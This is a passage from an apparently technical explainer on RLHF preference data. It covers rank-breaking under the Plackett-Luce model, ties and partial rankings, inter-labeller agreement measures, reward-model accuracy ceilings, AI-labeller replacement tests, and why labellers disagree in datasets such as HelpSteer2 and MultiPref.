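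These weights may not suit human labellers. The weights rely heavily on the order of the last few completions, and the Plackett-Luce model assumes that a labeller chooses between the two worst as reliably as between any other two with the same gap in scores. Someone who has already placed seven answers may not care much which of the last two is worse. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists because people struggle to compare many items at once. They cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, whereas OpenAI's longest lists had nine.

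Real preferences may not follow the Plackett-Luce model. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues tested several ways of splitting rankings on a public dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They believe the model fits these rankings badly, so they no longer expected the all-pairs fit to converge on the same scores as the full formula. If the model is wrong, there may be no true scores of the kind it assumes, and each method will converge on the scores that fit best by its own criterion.

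### Why fewer pairs can be worse

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that training only on the comparisons between neighbours in a ranking gives the wrong scores unless all the completions are equally good. This is true even though those comparisons are enough to reconstruct the ranking (eight of them for nine completions).

In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, completions A and C are neighbours only when B is not between them. That excludes the ranking A, B, C, which is the most common and puts A furthest ahead of C. In the remaining rankings, A beats C 81% of the time, although the true figure is 88%. The estimated gap between their scores would therefore be 1.42 instead of 2. More data would not correct this error, because every new ranking is filtered in the same way.

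A sound way to remove the overlap between pairs is to pair up the completions before anyone ranks them, with each completion in only one pair. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the results for these pairs are independent. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) relies on this independence in some of its tests for whether two groups of people have different preferences. But this method yields only four comparisons from a ranking of nine completions, while using all 36 pairs gives about as much precision as 11 independent comparisons.

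Even those four may not be independent in practice. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses the same property of the model to show that a single long ranking can replace several separate comparisons, but warns that this benefit may be an artefact of the model. If a list contained several copies of the same two items, each pair of copies would count as a fresh judgement under the model, but a person would probably not judge them independently. The same doubt applies when the completions differ, because a labeller who prefers short answers will tend to pick the shorter one in all four pairs, and the four comparisons will partly reflect that single preference.

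### Partial rankings

Labellers don't always provide a complete ranking. They may name only the best completion, or only the worst, or put several in a group without ordering them. A developer can still extract every pair that a partial ranking implies and give all the pairs equal weight. Khetan and Oh point out that this can leave an error in the scores that remains even with unlimited data.

Suppose that labellers see the same three completions, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0, and report only the worst. Adding up the Plackett-Luce probabilities in the table gives a 70.2% chance that they name C, 24.5% that they name B and 5.3% that they name A. Each report gives two pairs. If C is the worst, for example, then A beats C and B beats C. A beats B whenever B is named the worst, and B beats A whenever A is, so A has 24.5 wins over B for every 5.3 losses, a win rate of 82% compared with the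 true 73%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would converge on scores of about 2.58, 1.05 and 0.

The order is right, but A's lead over B is about 50% too big. The developer would see no sign of this error, because the three win rates fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

If labellers report only the best of the three, the problem does not arise. They name A 66.5% of the time and B 24.5%, a ratio of 2.72, which is what a one-point gap implies. The model chooses the best completion first, in a single step whose odds depend directly on the scores. The worst completion is whatever remains after all the other steps, so A comes last only if it loses to both B and C. Pairs taken from reports of the worst therefore miss most of A's losses to B, because A usually still finishes ahead of C.

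Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, turned this into a general rule. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a developer who pairs the completion in a given position with any completion ranked below it must pair it with all of them. Reports of the best of three completions satisfy this rule, as do complete rankings split into every possible pair. Comparing only neighbours violates the rule, because the first-place completion is paired only with the second.

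For example, a labeller might rank A first, then B, C and D as an unordered group, then E, then F. This ranking implies 12 pairs. Khetan and Oh's method keeps A's five wins and E's win over F, because A and E are each ranked against every other completion. It discards the six wins of B, C and D over E and F. These six pairs also reflect the labeller's preferences, but including them with equal weight would distort the scores.

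However, whether a developer should drop the suspect pairs depends on how much data they have, because dropping them can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Khetan and Oh ran simulations comparing their estimator with one that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs, all weighted equally. The random-pair estimator generally converges to the wrong scores as the amount of data grows, but in small samples it can have the smaller error because its results vary less.

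Which comparisons are sound also depends on how people produce rankings. Azari Soufiani and colleagues considered a mirror image of the Plackett-Luce model, in which labellers in effect eliminate the worst completion first and work upwards. The rule then reverses, so reports of the worst are sound but reports of the best are not. If the noise in people's perceptions is normally distributed, only complete rankings with all their pairs are sound. Using every pair, as OpenAI did, is the only choice that works under all three models, provided the formula for each pair matches the noise.

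### Ties

The Plackett-Luce model does not allow ties. If perceived quality is a score plus continuous noise, two completions will almost never be exactly equal, so Azari Soufiani and colleagues ignore the possibility. Labellers do report ties, though, and OpenAI dropped them before training.

Dropping ties can exaggerate the differences between completions. Suppose 100 labellers compare A and B: 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. Without the ties, A wins 30 of 40 comparisons, or 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the scores. If each tie counts as half a win for each completion, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41, little more than a third as large. Forcing the 60 undecided labellers to choose would also give about 60%, provided they choose at random.

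If each pair has only one label, nobody can see these percentages for a single pair, but the effect should still appear across many similar pairs. If labellers usually see no difference between two styles of answer but favour one style whenever they do see a difference, the reward model will learn mostly from the cases where they favoured that style.

A tie also turns a complete ranking into a partial one. If a labeller puts A first, ties B with C, and puts D last, A's three wins satisfy the rule for Plackett-Luce rankings, but the wins of B and C over D do not. It's hard to say how much this matters, because Khetan and Oh's analysis assumes that the pattern of ordered and unordered positions is fixed before anyone ranks, whereas a labeller declares a tie because two particular completions seem alike. Their results don't show the size or direction of any bias from ties. The proof that all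 pairs lead to the right scores no longer applies either, because it needs complete rankings.

### What a forced ranking hides

A single labeller's preferences may form a cycle, which no ranking can express. Someone comparing the basil answers a pair at a time might prefer the long answer to the short one because it covers freezing, the short answer to the question because it helps, and the question to the long answer because they would rather reply to a question than read advice about potted plants when their basil is cut.

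If this person has to rank the three answers, they must reverse at least one of these choices. Three of the possible rankings reverse only one. Whichever they pick, the reversed choice enters the training data as an ordinary preference, with no record that the ranking format caused it. A cycle among several labellers is different, because it can arise even if each person's own ranking is consistent.

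Asking about each pair separately would reveal the cycle, but the cycle could be hard to distinguish from noise. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a cycle in 12.7% of sets of three independent judgements, and the figure rises to 25% if the completions are equally good. The model gives both directions the same probability, so these accidental cycles should run each way equally often. A labeller with a real cycle would keep producing cycles in the same direction. To detect this, a developer would have to show the same three pairs to the same person several times, ideally far enough apart for them to forget their earlier answers.

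Rankings also omit how strongly a labeller prefers one completion to another. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently people choose one completion over the other, so a slight preference that everyone shares produces the same gap as a strong one. If 100 labellers all find A marginally clearer than B, A wins every comparison and the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart. The gap is only 0.41 if 60 labellers strongly prefer A and the other 40 slightly prefer B.

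A ranking gives some indirect evidence of how strongly the labeller prefers one completion to another, because the gap between first and ninth place is probably larger than the gap between fourth and fifth. But the loss uses only which completion in each pair ranked higher, and the closer pair contributes most of the gradient. Suppose the reward model has the nine completions in the right order, with adjacent scores half a point apart. The gradient from the fourth and fifth completions is then proportional to 0.38, and the gradient from the first and ninth to 0.02. The reward model therefore learns mainly from closely ranked pairs, where the labeller may have been least certain of the order.

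At least in its evaluations, OpenAI had labellers score each completion from 1 to 7 for overall quality, which gave a measure of how strongly they preferred one completion to another. InstructGPT's reward-model loss has no term for such scores, so a labeller who would have scored three completions 7, 6 and 1 contributes the same three pairs as one who would have scored them 7, 2 and 1.

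## How agreement between labellers is measured

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two people judging the same pair of completions give the same answer. When more than two people judge a pair, the usual method compares each person's answer with every other person's. Four labellers give six comparisons, so a 3–1 split has three agreements, or 50%, and a 2–2 split has two, or 33%.

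Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5). A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite a rate of 73% (±4) between the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. The screening test favoured people who ranked completions as the researchers did, yet the unscreened group agreed more. This needn't mean that the screening failed, because an agreement rate depends on the items as well as the people.

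Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task. Whether 72.6% is high depends on how often labellers would agree by chance. Two labellers who each pick between two completions at random would agree half the time.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers exceed chance agreement, as a fraction of the most they could exceed it by. If $p_o$ is their observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

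$$\kappa \;=\; \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is negative if they agree less often than chance would predict.

Suppose Ann and Ben each check whether 100 completions follow the user's instruction.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ann: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Two labellers agree on 80 of 100 completions, so their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. Each says yes half the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 25% of the completions and no to another 25%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

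Now suppose they check 100 completions from a better model. Both say yes to 75 and no to 5, and each rejects 10 that the other accepts. They still agree on 80, but each now says yes 85% of the time. Chance agreement rises to 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745, and kappa falls to 0.22.

The fall in kappa partly reflects a real drop in agreement about which completions to reject. Ben rejected 40 of the 50 completions that Ann rejected in the first set, but only 5 of the 15 she rejected in the second. The kappa of 0.22 should worry a developer who wants labellers to pick out the failures. The 80% agreement is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a second opinion would change a label.

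Skew matters less when labellers choose between two completions, because the order of the two is arbitrary. If the developer randomises the order, each position wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. InstructGPT's agreement rates of 72.6% and 77.3% then give kappas of 0.45 and 0.55.

These conversions ignore ties, which InstructGPT's labellers were allowed to give. If they had tied 10% of pairs and split the rest evenly, counting a tie as a third possible answer would make chance agreement 41.5%, and the same 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of 0.53.

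### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a five-point scale, that makes a 4 against a 5 as serious as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa instead squares the distance between the two scores, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

$$\kappa_w \;=\; 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two labels on the same item}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

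*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used this coefficient for NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, in which labellers scored completions from 0 to 4 on five qualities. In the final data, it was 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence. The coherence figure is probably low largely because the scores were skewed towards the top of the scale, averaging 3.64 out of 4. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that two labellers typically differed by a little under one point on both qualities, but coherence scores varied so little that chance alone would have produced small gaps.

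Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. It takes the share of labeller pairs that agree on each item, averages it over all items, and estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs in the whole dataset. Different people may label different items, but the standard form requires the same number of labels for every item.

For example, the five people who ranked the basil answers preferred A to both B and C by 3–2, and all five preferred B to C. The agreement rates are 40%, 40% and 100%, which average 60%. If chance agreement is set at 50%, kappa is 0.20. Fleiss' formula instead estimates chance agreement from the labels, so kappa depends on which completion is listed first in each pair. If an analyst lists each pair alphabetically, the first completion wins 11 of the 15 judgements, chance agreement is 61%, and kappa is −0.02. If the analyst lists the last pair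 as C and B instead, kappa is 0.17, although the judgements are the same. With thousands of pairs in random order, this problem almost disappears. With a handful of pairs, it is safer to fix chance agreement at 50%.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It has the same form as weighted kappa:

$$\alpha \;=\; 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

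Krippendorff's alpha lets the analyst choose how to measure disagreement. For unordered answers, any mismatch counts as 1, and for graded scores the analyst can use the squared difference between scores. Items may have different numbers of labels, and only items with a single label are left out. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha for this flexibility in a study of 20 datasets, because in most of them the items did not all have the same labellers.

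| Measure | Labellers | Kind of label | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered answers | Uses only items that both judged |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two | Graded scores | Uses only items that both judged |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, who may change between items | Unordered answers | Needs the same number of labels on every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Either | Accepts gaps, given at least two labels on an item |

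Researchers don't always follow this division. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 labellers, and Wang and colleagues say they chose Cohen's kappa over the measures for larger groups because several individuals rarely labelled the same set of items. That isn't a strong reason, since neither Fleiss' kappa nor Krippendorff's alpha requires the same people to label every item. In a large dataset, though, the choice makes little difference if the order of the labellers is arbitrary, because quadratic weighted kappa is then almost identical to alpha with squared gaps.

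### What agreement implies for reward models

Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the completion a labeller preferred. If labellers contradict one another, no model that gives each completion a single score can match them all.

The limit follows from the agreement rate if there are no ties and labellers are interchangeable, so that each judgement of a pair is like a random draw from the same population. For a given pair, let $q$ be the share of the population that prefers the more popular completion. Two random labellers both choose it with probability $q^2$, and both choose the other with probability $(1-q)^2$. A reward model does best by picking the more popular completion, which matches a random labeller's choice with probability $q$.

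It helps to write $d$ for the majority's lead, $q-(1-q)$. A 3–2 split in the population has a lead of 0.2, and a unanimous population has a lead of 1. Averaged over all pairs, the two quantities are

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1+\overline{d^2}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+\overline{d}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% means that $d^2$ averages 0.452, which is also the chance-corrected agreement. This doesn't determine the average of $d$, because different mixes of easy and hard pairs can produce the same agreement rate.

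A reward model's best possible accuracy is lowest, at 72.6%, if people are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, in which case the average lead is also 0.452. It is highest, at 83.6%, if every pair is equally hard and has a lead of $\sqrt{0.452}$, or 0.672. Any other mix gives a value in between. For the second group's agreement rate of 77.3%, the same calculation gives a range from 77.3% to 86.9%.

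This range makes InstructGPT's reward models hard to judge. They predicted the preferences of labellers in the training set with 72.4% (±0.4) accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6% (±0.9). If the agreement rate of 72.6% applies to the same kind of pairs, 72.4% could be close to the highest possible accuracy or 11 points below it. For labellers left out of training, the gap would be between 3 and 14 points.

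More labels per pair would narrow this range, but only from the fourth label on, when the two extremes start to look different. A third label wouldn't help, because the chance that three labellers all agree, $1-3q(1-q)$, and the agreement rate for two, $1-2q(1-q)$, both depend on $q(1-q)$, so either can be calculated from the other.

| Pairs in the dataset | Best accuracy | Three labels all match | Four labels all match | Four labels split 2–2 |
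|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% unanimous, the rest even | 72.6% | 59% | 52% | 21% |
| All equally hard | 83.6% | 59% | 49% | 11% |

These ceilings apply when each pair in the test set has one person's label. If the test label is the majority of three people's judgements, the ceiling for equally hard pairs rises to 93%, because the label is less noisy. In the other case the ceiling stays at 72.6%, because a majority of three on an evenly divided pair is as random as a single label. Two reward models' accuracies are therefore hard to compare if their developers tested them on different kinds of label.

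The assumption that labellers are interchangeable is also doubtful. A model given each labeller's identity could exceed the ceiling if each person's tastes were consistent. For the five basil labellers, a single set of scores can match at most three of the five judgements on A against B, but a model given information about which two people liked short answers could match all five.

### Agreement in published datasets

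In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured agreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the individual labels, including labels on pairs that HelpSteer2's publishers had removed. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref, where labellers could call a pair a tie. Omar and colleagues repeatedly drew three labels per pair from a sample of 300 pairs and got a similar result, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28.

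*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for a later NVIDIA dataset, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 over more than 40,000 pairs. Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled the data. The lowest figure for any part was 0.857, for prompts in languages other than English. Some of the labellers had relevant degrees or experience as software engineers, which may have helped, but the dataset was also filtered in a way that the data behind MultiPref's 0.268 was not.

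The next table compares these figures with others. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) calculated the agreement figures for MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between conversations with different models.

| Data | Labellers | Scale | Ties | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training team | About 40 in all | Ranking of 4 to 9 | Possible, dropped before training | 72.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
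| MT-Bench | 3 experts, about 2 per item | Choice | A third answer | 66%; Fleiss' kappa 0.49 | Calderon and colleagues |
| Graduate students on Anthropic prompts | 2 per pair | Choice | "No preference" possible | 59% | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
| MultiPref | 4 per pair | Slightly or significantly better | Possible | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 3 to 5 per pair | Five-point scores | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
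| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, final | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Five-point scores | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.791 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Six grades, −3 to +3 | Not offered | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |

The rows are not directly comparable. MT-Bench has a lower agreement rate than InstructGPT but a slightly higher chance-corrected figure (0.49 against 0.45), because its labellers had three answers to choose from and chance agreement was only about a third. Weighted kappa also treats small gaps as minor disagreements, even when they cross the midpoint. On HelpSteer3's scale, −1 means that the first completion is slightly better and +1 that the second is. If the weights depend on the difference between scores, two people who slightly prefer opposite completions count as being as far apart as two who prefer the same completion,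 one slightly (+1) and the other much more (+3).

Filtering is the biggest obstacle to comparing agreement figures. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. The team clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, and removed the work of labellers they considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Three people scored each completion at first, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. The team then kept only the three labels that agreed best. After these changes, kappa was 0.706. The team then discarded samples in which the remaining labels were still more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples and raised kappa to 0.791. In total, the team and their supplier excluded about half of all the labels collected.

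Clearer guidelines can make labellers agree more, but keeping only the labels that match raises measured agreement even when labellers agree no more than before. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two completions, at least three would make the same choice, so an analyst who kept the three labels that agree best would always find perfect agreement. At most about a fifth of HelpSteer2's samples had five labellers, since the average was 3.41 per sample, but these were the samples where people disagreed most. An agreement figure calculated after this selection describes only the labels that were kept, so it can't show how often two new labellers would agree.

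Filtering may not explain the entire gap between 0.389 and 0.791 for HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues converted each person's scores into a preference by subtracting one completion's score from the other's. If they calculated kappa on these differences, agreement would be harder to reach than on the scores themselves. Two people who both find a pair of completions poor will give similar scores, but subtraction removes that shared opinion and leaves only their view of which completion is less poor.

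Wang and colleagues say that early tests on HelpSteer2 showed agreement to be crucial for training, which supports filtering. A reward model they trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs did better on a standard benchmark than the same base model trained on other openly licensed datasets, some far larger. However, the datasets also differed in their prompts and completions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that people can disagree because their preferences differ, not only because someone misunderstood the task.

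HelpSteer3's filter works in a similar way, but a pair with mild disagreement can pass it and still be left out of training. Three remaining labels of −1, +1 and +1 are close enough to keep, but their average of 0.33 rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues excluded pairs with a score of 0 from reward-model training.

Researchers also disagree on how high a coefficient should be. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) write in *Common Law Annotations* that language researchers commonly treat a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 as sufficient. No unfiltered preference dataset in the table reaches that. Omar and colleagues require an alpha of only 0.2, because they regard even modest agreement on a subjective task as evidence of a shared signal. MultiPref meets this threshold, but Omar and colleagues' datasets of preferences between AI-generated images, videos and speech clips do not, with alphas of 0.12, 0.04 and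 0.01. Kappa is also less precise in small samples, and Lee and colleagues estimated from a pilot that its 95% margin of error was about ±0.1 with 50 items and ±0.05 with 400.

### When an AI labeller may replace a person

To decide whether a language model can replace human labellers, developers usually check how often it matches the majority label. People don't always match the majority either, so an accuracy of 68% could be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test uses the disagreement among people as the standard. It needs at least three human labellers and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items.

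1. Leave out one person, and measure on each item how well the AI's answer matches the answers of the remaining people. Do the same for the person left out.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the AI did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the AI. A draw counts for both.
3. Test statistically whether the AI's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the AI being cheaper.
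4. Repeat for each person, and correct for having run several tests. If the AI passes against at least half of the people, it may replace human labellers.

Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose Cara is one of three labellers. Over 100 pairs, the AI matches the other two better than she does on 15, she matches them better on 22, and they tie on 63. The AI therefore does at least as well as Cara on 78% of pairs, and she does at least as well as the AI on 85%. The seven-point gap is well inside the experts' margin, and a $t$-test gives a $p$-value of about 0.02 before correction. With the crowdworkers' margin, the same data would give no significant result. An AI can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and whether it passes can depend on how much the developer values cheaper labels.

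On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one model from 2024 passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared completions from different models. GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items there, but it didn't pass against any of the three experts when the researchers used all the data. This may be because there was little data, as each expert labelled only 82 items on average and most items had just two labels. Calderon and colleagues warn that heavy disagreement among people makes the test harder to pass, because it is then unclear who represents the group better. They see this as a useful sign of problems with the task or the labellers.

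Their test requires the same people to label every item, which 11 of Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets do not satisfy. The AltRA-Test does not require this. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this on many random samples of the items. The AI passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models from 2024 to 2026, which passed in 35% of combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

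This design has the opposite weakness when people barely agree. With three labels, replacing one person with a random answer leaves only one of the three pairs fully human, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. If people's alpha is 0.28, as in MultiPref, it would drop by about 0.19, far more than the margin of 0.07. If it is 0.05, it would drop by only 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.095, so a random labeller could pass. Omar and colleagues saw this happen in simulations when alpha was below 0.1, which is one reason they recommend using the test only above 0.2.

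Both tests favour labellers who agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when people choose between fixed answers, an AI that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing AI labellers. No individual with their own opinions could score as well. If such an AI replaced the five basil labellers, the data would no longer show that two of them preferred the short answer to the long one. Both groups of researchers offer variants of their tests for cases where minority views matter.

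### Labellers who agree and are wrong

A group can also raise its agreement without getting closer to the truth. Lee and colleagues had six pairs of researchers write guidelines for scoring chatbot replies on how appropriate, informative and humanlike they were. Two of the pairs kept labelling the same replies and discussing their differences until their average kappa reached 0.7. They then reached 0.7 on a new set of replies with less discussion. But in all three categories, researchers agreed more with their own partner than with members of the other pair, who had started from the same definitions. Each pair had settled difficult cases by its own rules. An outsider who saw only one pair's kappa could not have known that another careful team would score the replies differently.

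The experiment had too few pairs to show how common this is, but Lee and colleagues cite a starker case from SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. Crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed well with one another, but the crowdworkers' scores were uncorrelated with the experts'. At least one group must have been measuring something other than what the task was meant to measure, and the agreement within each group doesn't show which group it was.

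Shared ignorance has the same effect. One answer to the basil question might confidently recommend the fridge, where the leaves go black, and be better written than a correct answer. If none of the five labellers has ever kept basil, they may all prefer the wrong answer. Their agreement would then be perfect and the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy would be 100%, but a model that reached this ceiling would have learned to reward bad advice.

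An AI labeller with the same false belief as the human labellers would pass either replacement test, and Omar and colleagues say that theirs can't detect errors that people and the AI share. They could compare the test's verdicts with the truth on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known contents. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a typical person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people were correct about 94% of the time on those photographs, and preference data rarely comes with known correct answers.

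## Why labellers disagree

Just as labellers can agree and all be wrong, they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Standard RLHF nevertheless treats disagreement mostly as error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences, identify three premises behind this practice:

1. Each labeller has a preference between the completions.
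2. The labelling task captures that preference.
3. When labellers disagree, combining their labels recovers the true signal.

If all three hold, more labels solve the problem. Suppose completion A is better than B and each labeller independently picks it 70% of the time. A majority of three labellers picks A 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

But a 70–30 split in the labels can also come from two groups whose preferences consistently differ. A majority vote would then become more likely to choose A as more labels are collected, just as before, even though the other 30% of labels would not be mistakes.

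Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the premises are reasonable when one completion is clearly better. The first premise fails if a labeller has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. The second fails if labellers understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on, so they are answering three different questions. The third fails if people want different things. Most work on labeller disagreement challenges the third premise, but Ghafouri and colleagues mainly challenge the first two.

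### Five sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from mistakes. A user in HelpSteer2 asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and one completion recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A labeller who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer that completion.

Some disagreements come from ambiguous prompts. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database), one completion described itself as a robust and scalable server and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, either of which could be what the user wanted.

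Labellers who all understand the request can still differ in taste. Two completions to another prompt both gave a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and there is no correct answer about which is the better nonsense verse. Labellers can also differ in their values, and so disagree about what a model ought to do. For a prompt requesting acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one completion contained a list of them and the other a statement that there were none.

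Finally, a labeller may have no stable preference. In PRISM, one participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same greeting back each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

A single label looks the same in all five cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the labeller again or change something about the task.

| Source | If the same person judges again | What should reduce the disagreement |
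|---|---|---|
| Mistake | May correct it on a closer reading | Pointing out the error, or allowing more time |
| Ambiguous prompt | Same answer, if they read the prompt the same way | Stating what the user meant |
| Taste | Same answer | Nothing in the task |
| Values | Same answer | Nothing in the task, though argument might |
| No stable preference | Often a different answer | Offering "no preference" as an answer |

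These tests miss mistakes that a labeller makes every time, for example because they believe that basil belongs in the fridge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repetition also can't detect people who consistently interpret "helpful" in their own way, so they suggest interviewing labellers about how they understood the criteria.

Taste and values are especially hard to separate, because both should produce consistent answers. One possible test is to ask labellers whether they would mind other users receiving the completion they rejected. Someone who likes short answers probably wouldn't mind if others got long ones, but someone who objects to hitting animals probably wouldn't want the model to recommend it to anyone.

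### Causes of disagreement in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues studied why labellers disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mainly from real users. They call preferences diverging if labellers of the same pair prefer opposite completions and at least one of those preferences is more than slight. Three slight preferences for A and one strong preference for B therefore count as diverging, but a 2–2 split of slight preferences doesn't.

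By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 had diverging preferences. HelpSteer2's preferences come from differences between scores, with a one-point gap counted as slight and a larger gap as significant.

The two percentages don't show that MultiPref's labellers were more divided, because MultiPref has four labels on every pair while many pairs in HelpSteer2 have three, and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. If 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, three labellers will disagree 48% of the time and four will disagree 59% of the time. Strong disagreement was more common in HelpSteer2. In 15% of its pairs, one labeller significantly preferred one completion and another significantly preferred the other, compared with 11% in MultiPref.

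Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories to explain why people disagreed. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories the same way.

| Cause | Example of the difference between completions | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
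| Format | Comparing two cities' hot pots feature by feature, or city by city | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Describing a database server, or acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | More or less technical accounts of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Recommending the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
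| Refusal over safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that individual labellers frequently disagreed about the right length, although on average they may prefer long answers, as people often say. Refusals were rarely a cause in HelpSteer2, probably because of its prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. All the labellers were fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's were all based in the United States, so we can't tell from either dataset how often people with less in common would disagree about values.

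The categories overlap. Their shares add up to 161% in MultiPref and 162% in HelpSteer2, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than labelling errors, explain most disagreements, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75% of them. Errors may still have contributed to those cases, because a long completion can also contain a mistake that only some labellers notice.

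The samples are also small, so a share of 38% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 13 with 50. The difference between 38% and 44% for verbosity could therefore easily be chance. The coders agreed moderately, with kappas just under 0.6 for choosing exactly the same set of causes. It seems safe to say that verbosity causes disagreement more often than errors do in MultiPref, where the gap is 24 points, but the order of the middle categories could change with another sample or team of coders.

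A more basic problem is that the shares reflect what the coders thought caused each disagreement. Nobody shortened the 356-word answer about necklaces to test whether the labellers would then agree. The categories also do not allow for disagreements that had no underlying reason. Each labeller judged a pair only once, so if one had picked at random, a coder could still have attributed the disagreement to verbosity because the completions differed in length.

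### Labels without a stable preference

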